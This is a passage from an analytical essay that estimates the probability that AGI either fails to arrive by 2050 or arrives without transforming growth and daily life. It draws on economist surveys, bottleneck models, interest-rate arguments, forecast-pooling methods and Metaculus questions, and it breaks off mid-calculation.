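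Critics object that the steps are correlated. If AGI turns out to need little computation, it will be cheap to run, need fewer chips and power plants, and arrive sooner, which leaves less time for a war to stop it. A forecaster who overlooks this counts the same difficulty several times. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge the danger, citing Nate Silver, who once gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination by treating it as six stages with a 50% chance each. They reply that each of their probabilities assumes success at the earlier steps. For example, they expect a world on its way to AGI to build chip factories far faster than today, but also to face a higher risk of war and regulation.

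That reply is only partly convincing. The probability given for scaling up chips and power puts equal weight on seven levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. But if AGI has already become cheap to run, the highest levels are much less likely. Leaving out the top three raises the probability of that step from 46% to 79%.

Another objection is that the list leaves out other routes to AGI. AI that could do only AI research might solve the remaining problems itself, including robotics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that their steps are general enough to cover any route, and that earlier technologies with similar feedback did not take off suddenly. Steam engines helped mine the coal that powered them, yet British income per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the eighteenth century. They also argue that research depends more on willingness to spend than on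 the supply of clever people. Wiblin finds some support for this in Anthropic's documents, which imply that its research depends more on computing power than on staff numbers. METR found that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed, which is evidence against their view, but a doubling is much less than a takeoff.

The essay's best defence is that its method doesn't produce a tiny number for every question: the last column of its table of steps gives 41% by 2100. That doesn't show that the inputs for 2043 were right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give no figure for 2050. If the hazard were constant between 2043 and 2100, the chance by the end of 2050 would be about 7%, which leaves a 93% chance that AI can't yet do nearly all work cheaply and at scale. The chance that AGI itself is absent must be lower, because AGI could exist for years before anyone had built enough robots and power plants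 to meet the essay's definition.

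## Estimating the chance that AI arrives but growth and daily life stay on trend

If AGI arrives before 2050, life could still go on much as before, with the world economy growing by about 3% a year and most adults going to work. Companies, governments and households might take decades to change how they do things, which would only delay a transformation. Or AI might make some work almost free while the work it can't do limits overall growth, which could prevent a transformation if that limit lasts.

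Most economists expect growth to stay close to its past rate even if AI becomes extremely capable, while some growth models allow it to be ten times as fast. The disagreement is mainly about how much human work AI will replace, and how soon. American data up to late 2026 are compatible with both views.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI affects society only when people put it to use, which takes a long time even if the models improve quickly. Neither a breakthrough tomorrow nor a disappointing new model would therefore be evidence for or against their view.

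*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on a paper he co-wrote, divides the path from invention to impact into four stages, using software as an example. First researchers develop a language model, then a company builds it into a code editor, and then individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage people adapt more deeply, perhaps by having software made for each user.

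Each stage has its own maximum speed. A company can release a product to hundreds of millions of people at once, but those people need time to learn to use it, and the last stage may require new laws or reorganised institutions. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

The usual precedent is factory electrification, which took two to four decades to produce large productivity gains. Factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Similarly, American companies had been buying computers for decades before productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s.

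These precedents don't show that 2050 is too early for a transformation, because two to four decades after ChatGPT's release in 2022 falls between 2042 and 2062. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios are only meaningful to people who already expect superintelligence. Their view therefore gives no probability for 2050, although people often cite it as if it did.

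Slow adoption also makes a transformation harder to notice. A technology that eventually doubles output adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth if its effects arrive over ten years, but less than 2 points if they take forty.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people overestimate how fast AI is spreading because they confuse access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

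Those figures are from before AI agents became widely used in 2026. The leading AI companies' revenue was on track to grow more than sixfold that year, to a rate of only about 0.2% of world output. But if it then doubled each year, it would equal a tenth of today's world output by about the end of 2032. Revenue growth will probably slow long before that, because programmers were unusually easy customers to win. Still, growth this fast is hard to reconcile with AI being adopted as slowly as electricity was.

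### Bottlenecks

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 50 who do task A and 50 who do task B, and every unit of output needs the same amount of both. AI then becomes able to do A for free. The 50 workers who did A move to B, so the economy can do twice as much B, and output doubles. Output can't rise any further, however good AI becomes at A, because B now limits it.

In general, if tasks worth a share *s* of output become free and nothing can take the place of the rest, output can grow by a factor of at most

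1 / (1 − *s*)

How much this adds to yearly growth depends on how quickly it happens:

| Share of output from tasks that become free | Maximum increase in output | Extra growth if it takes 24 years | Extra growth if it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.9% a year | 7% a year |
| 80% | 5 times | 6.9% a year | 17% a year |
| 90% | 10 times | 10% a year | 26% a year |
| 99% | 100 times | 21% a year | 58% a year |

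Ten years of 30% growth would require AI to take over about 90% of the economy, if other sources of growth contributed their usual 3%. Growth would then return to normal, unless AI could also do the remaining tasks or speed up progress in them. These growth figures are upper limits because they assume that all displaced workers can do the remaining work. If only half of the workers who used to do task A could do task B, output would rise by 50% instead of doubling.

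Economists know a milder form of this problem as Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, while a factory worker makes far more in an hour. As manufactured goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and slowly improving services come to make up most of the economy. Similarly, the faster AI makes some tasks cheaper, the less further improvement in those tasks adds to growth.

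Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is already running into bottlenecks. In the workflows they have looked at, AI tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints still slow the rest. They add that people in law and scientific research often use higher productivity to compete harder, which does little for society.

The example depends on two strong assumptions, that AI never learns to do B and that people can't replace B with something else. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it would leave physical work to people. But once A is free, everyone spends their money on B, so a company that automated even part of it could make a fortune. People also find substitutes when something gets expensive, just as many listen to recordings instead of hiring musicians. Bottlenecks caused by laws, the length of clinical trials, or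 a preference for human company are harder to remove.

AI might also speed up its own adoption, which electricity could not do. An AI agent might learn a company's procedures, move its records to a new system and train its staff. New companies built around AI could also take customers from old ones that are slow to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits lie outside AI systems, so no improvement in the systems' design will overcome them. This is convincing for hospitals and courts but less so for software, and it hardly applies to research inside AI companies, where the developers and the users are the same people. Narayanan and Kapoor admit their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near that point, but a year later METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, which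 is a reason to give their view less weight.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This matters for forecasts about 2050 because growth could stay on trend for years while people still do the last essential tasks, then rise sharply when AI takes over those tasks.

### What economists expect

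The most detailed evidence on what economists think comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent eight hours on average and explained their reasoning in writing.

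They considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people can:

- *Slow:* AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- *Moderate:* AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
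- *Rapid:* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%.

Everyone then forecast American GDP growth, first overall and then on the assumption that each scenario happened. The table gives median forecasts of average yearly growth, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets for the last column:

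| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) |

Even if robots could work in any factory by 2030, the median economist would expect growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, less than the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Still, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast, which is about as much as it has grown since 2016.

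The overall growth forecast of 2.5% also includes a larger contribution from AI than it seems to. Karger and colleagues compared it with two official or private forecasts for the late 2040s, which were 1.3% and 1.6%, partly because the population is ageing. Economists therefore seem to expect AI to add about a percentage point to growth, which would roughly cancel out the slowdown. They also expect AI to assist with 40% of working hours by 2050, up from about 3% in 2024.

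Work would change more than growth in the rapid scenario. Economists expect only 55% of adults to have a job or be looking for one in 2050, down from 62% today, and they attribute roughly half of the fall to AI. Median household income would reach $100,000 in today's dollars, compared with $93,000 in the overall forecast. Average life satisfaction would hardly change.

The reason the economists gave most often for expecting so little growth was slow and uneven adoption, with electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Others expected trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips to offset the gains. Forecasters with the highest growth estimates for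 2030 mostly expected AI to make major scientific breakthroughs.

The forecasts may be low partly because the survey prominently displayed past growth rates, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have anchored respondents. They contacted 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for this made little difference. Only two of them were from the group of well-known economists the researchers had hoped to include.

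The 14% also covers only the period up to 2030. Someone who expected the rapid scenario's abilities in 2032 would have put it under "moderate" or "slow". The overall forecast for 2045 to 2049 is the better guide to what economists expect by 2050 because it also includes the possibility that those abilities arrive after 2030.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

Cunningham (2025) argued that forecasters disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

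| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economy was therefore more than fifty times as important as disagreement about AI's abilities. The same was true for 2050.

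The economists' forecasts make this result less surprising. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If two economists gave it 6.7% and 20%, and both expected rapid progress to add one percentage point to growth, their different probabilities would separate their growth forecasts by only 0.13 points. The gap would be 2.7 points if both expected rapid progress to add 20. The finding therefore describes people who mostly think that even extremely capable AI would have modest effects, and it can't explain why they disagree with someone who expects explosive growth.

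The scenarios were also broad. Two people forecasting growth in the rapid scenario could imagine very different AI, one slightly better than human workers and the other far beyond them. Karger and colleagues accept that some of what they count as disagreement about economics could be about capabilities, but they found little sign of this in the written explanations.

A later group of forecasters provides some support for their conclusion. In February 2026, respondents on the LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the economists had, but made much the same economic forecasts. Expecting better AI doesn't seem to be enough to change many experts' minds about growth.

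### Models that predict explosive growth

Estimates from published models vary far more than those of the surveyed economists. In a research review, Karger and colleagues report Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. If these gains continued until 2050, the economy would be between about 2% and 36% larger than it would otherwise be.

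At the other extreme, Anton Korinek models a world with AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Trammell and Korinek review models with even faster growth, driven by the feedback loop from automated research. Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth about a 50% chance by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

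The modest and explosive models are more compatible than their results suggest. Acemoglu considers tasks that current AI can do and companies can profitably automate, and he finds that most are of low value or that AI can't yet do them reliably. The explosive models assume AI that can replace nearly all workers. In the bottleneck table, Acemoglu's case matches the first row, or much less automation than that, and the explosive models match the last row.

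The rapid scenario is close to that starting point, because AI in it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Yet no group's median growth forecast was close to 30%. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and found only a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% in the late 2040s, even in the rapid scenario. Either the economists think "most tasks" leaves out something essential, or they expect adoption to take longer than the roughly 15 years between 2030 and the late 2040s.

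The second explanation requires a very long delay in adoption. If AI could do nearly all work at the cost of human labor in 2030, a company that waited until 2045 to use it would have to compete for 15 years with companies that hadn't waited. Laws could protect it in some industries and countries, but probably not in all of them. Tasks that AI still can't do seem a better reason to expect low growth, though that reason gets weaker as AI learns more of them.

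### LEAP's ratings of AI's impact by 2040

Growth is only one measure of change. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to rate the impact AI will have had by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to compare technologies by their effect on society. These were the average probabilities:

| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
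|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and below: technology of the decade or less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution, the printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Only level 9, which includes the Industrial Revolution, and level 10 can count as transformation. Electricity changed daily life enormously, but over several decades, and growth stayed within its usual range. The experts' chance that nothing transformative happens by 2040 is therefore at least 65%, the sum of their 30% for level 7 and below and their 35% for level 8.

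It could be well above 65%, because level 9 is a mixed category. The printing press had profound effects on religion, politics and science without any visible jump in economic growth. An expert who rates AI at level 9 may have a similar kind of change in mind.

The ratings also fit poorly with the panel's other answers. In the same survey, the median expert's figures implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, yet experts on average gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35% chance by 2040. Part of the gap comes from comparing a median with an average, and AI could have huge effects without meeting the institute's strict definition of AGI. Some people probably also find it easier to call AI the technology of the millennium than to forecast what that would involve.

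Experts have raised their ratings since the Forecasting Research Institute first asked in the summer of 2025. They now give a 70% chance to level 8 or above, up from 63%, but the chance they give to level 9 or above has risen only from 32% to 35%. Most of the change is a shift from comparing AI to credit cards to comparing it to electricity, so the chance of transformation has changed little.

### Growth, productivity and jobs in 2026

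American data show an investment boom but no break from the growth trend. The economy grew at annual rates of 2.5% and 2.2% in the first two quarters of 2026, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, but early estimates can change a lot. The second-quarter figure was revised up from 1.5%.

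Much of the growth came from building AI rather than using it. A data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive. In the third quarter, investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) reports that Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics expects growth to rely increasingly on an investment boom driven by AI and defence.

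If AI were making workers much more productive, the effect should appear in output per hour. Government statisticians now put US growth in output per hour at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025 (Parkiet, *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% but was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Productivity growth has therefore slowed slightly while AI progress has sped up.

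Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed, but it can't explain all of the improvement, because the later period starts three years before ChatGPT was released.

Jobs have changed little overall. Total hours worked rose 0.2% in the year to the third quarter, and in September employers had 7.5 million vacancies and laid off 1.6 million people, both about the same as in August. The clearest sign of a possible effect is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19%. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at companies that had adopted AI, so something other than AI may be responsible.

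These data show that no transformation is under way yet. They are weak evidence about 2050, because an effect that doubles every year can be too small to notice for years. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2026 and its contribution doubled each year, it would still add less than one point in 2029 but over 25 points in 2034. The 2026 figures would be the same if the contribution stayed at 0.1 points.

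### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that fast progress in computing can cause explosive growth across the whole economy only if computing easily replaces other things. Consumers would have to shift spending towards products that computing makes cheap, or companies would have to replace workers with computers and software.

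Each route should produce measurable signs before growth takes off. If the products that improve fastest are easy substitutes for everything else, people should spend a growing share of their income on them. If computers easily replace workers, capital's share of income should rise, computers and software should make up a growing share of capital, and productivity and wages should rise faster and faster.

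Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but at a pace that left a singularity many decades away. His data ended before modern AI became widely used.

The figures for late 2026 give a similar result, though the signs he had already found are now stronger. Workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, and investment in computing equipment has soared. But productivity growth has not risen sharply, and real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the year. Labour's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition between companies. On a slightly different measure, the economists in Karger and colleagues' study expect it to fall from about 55% in 2025 to 50% in 2050, or to 45% with rapid AI progress. That would be a large fall, but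 far smaller than a singularity implies.

The tests work best if computers replace workers gradually. If AI suddenly became able to do the last essential tasks, wages, productivity and growth might all change within a few years, and the tests would give little warning.

### What interest rates show

Investors have money at stake in the long-run future, so their expectations may be more honest than survey answers. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. (Halperin is also one of Karger's co-authors.)

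Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and that people who expect AI to kill them have even less. If many people expected either outcome, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). But when the three wrote, 30-year American government bonds paid only about 1.5% above inflation.

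In a standard formula, the real interest rate roughly equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect in their consumption. If impatience is 1% a year and expected growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. If people were certain that growth would later jump to 30%, the rate on long-term bonds would be much higher.

However, the same reasoning shows that rates barely respond to a modest *chance* of explosive growth. Suppose investors expect 2% growth for 20 years, followed by a possible ten years at 30%:

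| Chance of explosive growth | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 11.7% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond's payout is worth most to its owner if growth stays low. If growth explodes, the owner will be rich and hardly need the money. The bond's price therefore mostly reflects the scenario without a transformation.

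Low interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they can't show whether investors give it no chance or a 20% chance. Rates would differ by 0.7 percentage points between those two cases, and they often move by more than that because of inflation, central banks or government borrowing. Long-term real rates had risen to about 2.5% by 2025, and nobody can tell how much of that rise, if any, was due to AI.

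The argument also assumes that ordinary savers expect to share in the gains. If they expect most of the new income to go to the owners of AI companies, they might save more, either because they fear losing their jobs or because they want to buy shares while they can, and that would push interest rates down. Investors may also be wrong. Someone who thinks so can bet against long-term bonds but might wait decades for the bet to pay off, so a few well-informed people can't easily correct the price.

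### How the chance depends on when AGI arrives

The chance that growth and daily life are still on trend in 2050 depends heavily on when AGI arrives, because an early arrival leaves more time for adoption and for AI to remove bottlenecks. Suppose the transformation has a constant yearly chance of starting once AGI exists. The table gives the chance that it has not started by the end of 2050:

| AGI arrives at the end of | 0.5% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
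|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 90% | 54% | 36% | 12% |
| 2035 | 93% | 63% | 46% | 21% |
| 2040 | 95% | 74% | 60% | 35% |
| 2045 | 98% | 86% | 77% | 59% |

The first column roughly matches the forecast of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, who gave a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid by 2030. With a 3% chance each year, the median delay is 23 years, near the short end of the range for electrification. With a 10% chance, it is under seven years, which would fit AI that speeds up its own adoption and quickly learns the remaining tasks.

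The economists' figure seems too high for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. Their precedents are technologies that could not do research or help with their own adoption, and AI revenue is already growing much faster than those precedents suggest. But a 10% yearly chance of leaving the trend seems too high for a whole economy in which physical work, regulation and long construction times still matter. A yearly chance of 3% to 5% is a reasonable compromise, though it rests more on judgement than measurement. It gives a 36% to 54% chance that growth and daily life are still on trend in 2050 if AGI arrives in 2030, and 60% to 74% if it arrives in 2040.

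A constant yearly chance also implies that the transformation will come eventually. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI never removes the bottlenecks preventing it, those ranges rise to 49–64% for AGI in 2030 and 68–79% for AGI in 2040.

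## Combining the evidence into a probability for 2050

The status quo persists if AGI doesn't arrive by 2050, or if it arrives but growth and daily life stay on trend. Let *N* be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive, and *S* the chance that it transforms nothing by 2050 if it does arrive. The chance that the status quo persists is then

*N* + (1 − *N*) × *S*

The factor (1 − *N*) is needed because AGI can fail to transform society only if it arrives. Without this factor, a 60% chance of no arrival and a 50% chance of no transformation if AGI arrives would add up to 110%.

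These three cases are illustrations, not estimates:

| Case | No AGI by 2050 (*N*) | No transformation if AGI arrives (*S*) | Status quo persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Middle | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Slow | 75% | 50% | 87.5% |

The values of *N* are close to those that forecasters hold. A constant hazard of 10% a year gives 8%, the LEAP experts' median implies 60% once corrected for the chance that AGI never arrives this century, and Laplace's rule gives 75%.

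In the fast case, 18 of the 28 percentage points come from worlds where AGI exists but has changed little, while in the slow case, 75 of the 87.5 points come from worlds without AGI. Thinking about adoption and bottlenecks is therefore most useful to people who expect AGI soon, although they usually argue about when it will arrive.

Someone who can't choose between the cases can average them:

| Weight on fast, middle and slow | Status quo persists |
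|---|---|
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 78% |
| One third each | 65% |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 56% |
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 45% |

The weight on the fast case affects the answer most. Moving 10 points of weight to it, five from each of the other two cases, lowers the answer by almost 6 points. Moving 10 points from the middle case to the slow one raises it by less than one point.

The fast and middle cases differ mainly because of *N*. Changing only *N* in the fast case to 60% raises the answer from 28% to 68%, while changing only *S* to 50% raises it to 55%. But *S* in the fast case is the easiest number in the table to dispute. If AGI arrives at the end of 2030, an *S* of 20% requires a yearly chance of transformation of nearly 8%, well above the 3% to 5% that seemed reasonable earlier. With an *S* of 50% in all three cases, the equally weighted average is 74%.

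The two inputs also depend on each other, since a later arrival of AGI leaves less time for a transformation before 2050. On the LEAP experts' figures, half of the chance of AGI by 2050 falls after 2039, so an *S* of 50% is probably too low for the middle case. With an *S* of 70%, the chance that nothing transformative happens by 2050 would be 88%.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

Statisticians call the averages above a linear pool. The main alternative is a logarithmic pool, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes as the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds. The odds of the status quo persisting are 0.39 to 1 in the fast case, 4 to 1 in the middle case and 7 to 1 in the slow case. Their geometric mean is 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 69%, compared with 65% from the linear pool. The median probability of the three cases is 80%.

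The choice of pooling method matters more when someone gives a very low probability. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the linear pool is 5.5% and the logarithmic pool is 3.2%. If the second expert instead says 0.01%, the linear pool falls only to 5%, while the logarithmic pool falls to 0.3%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* counts this in favour of logarithmic pooling, because it gives more weight to an expert's judgment that something is very unlikely. This is an advantage only if the experts have good reasons for such low probabilities.

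*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool. Its example is someone who trusts two experts in general but has no idea which one to trust here. If one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of the event is the average of their two probabilities. The fast, middle and slow cases are rival accounts of how AI works and how economies respond to it, so a linear pool suits them better than averaging log odds.

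A pooled forecast should sometimes be more extreme than any individual forecast. Suppose two people start at 50%, see separate and equally strong pieces of evidence, and each move to 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces would be at 84%. Moving a pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100% to allow for this is called extremizing. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that on any non-trivial problem, extremizing slightly is more likely to improve the forecast than to worsen it. But AGI forecasters have mostly read the same METR charts and surveys, so there is less separate evidence to combine and less reason to extremize.

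Pooling forecasts cannot correct a mistake they all share. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that if experts are overconfident and think alike, their linear pool may be overconfident too. If they disagree, the pool can be underconfident. Karger and colleagues warn that pooling well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one, and they use their pooled curves to show the range of economists' views, not as the most accurate forecast.

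### Scott Alexander's forecast

In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates arrival and adoption separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates a "diffusion gap", the time between that point and AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

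Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that gap to about ten years for AI because AI has spread faster so far. He thinks the gap could be much shorter if AGI speeds up its own adoption. He attributes almost all the chance of a longer gap to regulation, though he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

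He doesn't combine the two estimates into a figure for 2050. Doing it for him requires some added assumptions:

- Each date means the end of the year, and AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time within each period.
- After 2045, the yearly chance of AGI stays at its 2035–2045 average of about 6%. This gives an 82% chance of AGI by 2050.
- The gap is equally likely to be long whenever AGI arrives.
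- From the fourth year after AGI onwards, the gap has a constant 5.6% yearly chance of ending. His own figures imply this rate for years four to ten, but he gives none for later years.
- The status quo ends when AI does half of knowledge-work jobs.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that the gap is still open at the end of 2050 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 25% | 23% | 5.6 points |
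| 2028–2034 | 25% | 29% | 7.3 points |
| 2035–2045 | 25% | 49% | 12.3 points |
| 2046–2050 | 7% | 80% | 5.4 points |
| Later or never | 18% | No AGI | 18.2 points |

The total is about 49%, so someone whose median date for AGI is 2034 could still think there is an almost even chance that AI will be doing less than half of knowledge work in 2050.

This result depends heavily on what happens after a gap's tenth year, for which Alexander gives no number. The total falls to 35% if no gap lasts longer than 15 years, and rises to 62% if a gap that lasts ten years never closes before 2050. He omits the number because he expects other changes to make the idea of diffusion obsolete by then, which suggests he would prefer the lower figure. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP "goes vertical" soon afterwards.

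The last assumption is also doubtful. If knowledge work makes up half of the economy and half of it becomes free, the bottleneck formula limits the gain in output to a third. Spread over ten years, that would add about 3 percentage points to annual growth, a remarkable increase but well short of explosive growth. But an AI far more capable than people could transform the world through new inventions before most offices had adopted it.

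Alexander's dates are also conditional on there being no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research. But he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes unstoppable, and he thinks a good one could gain 20 to 50 years. If every such pause delayed a transformation until after 2050, the 49% chance of no transformation by then would rise to 69%. If only half of them did, it would rise to 59%. The 69% is probably too high, because a pause might come after AGI or end early if safety research went well.

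### What Metaculus asks

In November 2025, the 99 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) gave a 5% chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. Because the full question includes the condition "and without a major global conflict occurring", the forecast doesn't directly give the chance that AGI won't arrive by 2050.

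That is much narrower than the status quo persisting. It leaves out every world where AGI exists but growth and daily life are still on trend, which made up most of the total in the fast case, and every world where a major war happens but AI has transformed nothing. The chance of no AI-driven transformation is therefore at least 5%.

Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* helps to separate the chance of AGI from the chance of war. About 3,300 forecasters gave a 22% chance of such a war in September 2026. If war and AGI were independent, the chance of no AGI by 2050 would be the 5% chance of neither divided by the 78% chance of no war, or about 6%. If AGI never arrived in worlds with such a war, the chance would be 5% plus 22%, or 27%. The truth is probably in between, because a war could delay AGI without always preventing it. Forecasters might also count smaller wars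 as a "major global conflict", which would raise the 6% estimate.

The low figure fits the site's dates for AGI. In October 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a 75% chance of arrival by October 2036. If the yearly chance of arrival then stayed at its 2030–2036 level, the chance of no such system by 2050 would be about 5%.

We can estimate *S* from Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*. In January 2025, forecasters there gave a 60% chance that the world economy would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI, which puts *S* at 40%. With *N* at 6%, the status quo has a 44% chance of persisting. This is nearly nine times the 5% in the headline question, although both figures come from Metaculus forecasters. The 44% is also slightly too low, because AI that arrives after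 2035 has less than 15 years to produce such growth before 2050.

The growth forecasts are not very reliable. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the world economy to be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI. Yet in March 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* put AGI and the first year of 25% growth only about four years apart. The questions had 35 and 63 forecasters respectively, and the two groups may have had very different ideas of AGI.

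How Metaculus combines its forecasts also matters. In October 2024, it showed a median of 5.0% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor war. Most forecasters thought this outcome very unlikely, but a minority gave it a much higher chance. Using the mean instead of the median raises the chance of no AGI from 6% to 21%, if war is independent of AGI, and the chance that the status quo persists from 44% to 53%.

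Another question, Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), comes closer to the status quo. It uses the five possible futures in Aaronson and Barak's *Five Worlds of AI*, one of which is "AI-Fizzle". Aaronson and Barak gave the five no probabilities and thought humanity could move from one to another over time. In July 2025, forecasters gave AI-Fizzle an 11.8% chance of being the world of 2050. That is more than double the figure for neither AGI nor war, but it's less clear how a forecaster should classify a world in which AGI exists but hasn't yet changed the economy.

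### What quiet years should change

A forecast for 2050 should change every year that AGI doesn't arrive, even if nothing else happens. Suppose you give equal weight to a fast view, with a 20% hazard each year, and a slow view, with a 2% hazard. The fast view gives a 33% chance of getting through five years without AGI (0.8^5), and the slow view gives 90% (0.98^5). If the five years pass without it, the weight on the fast view should fall to

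0.33 / (0.33 + 0.90) = 27%

Continuing from the end of 2026, the forecast changes as follows:

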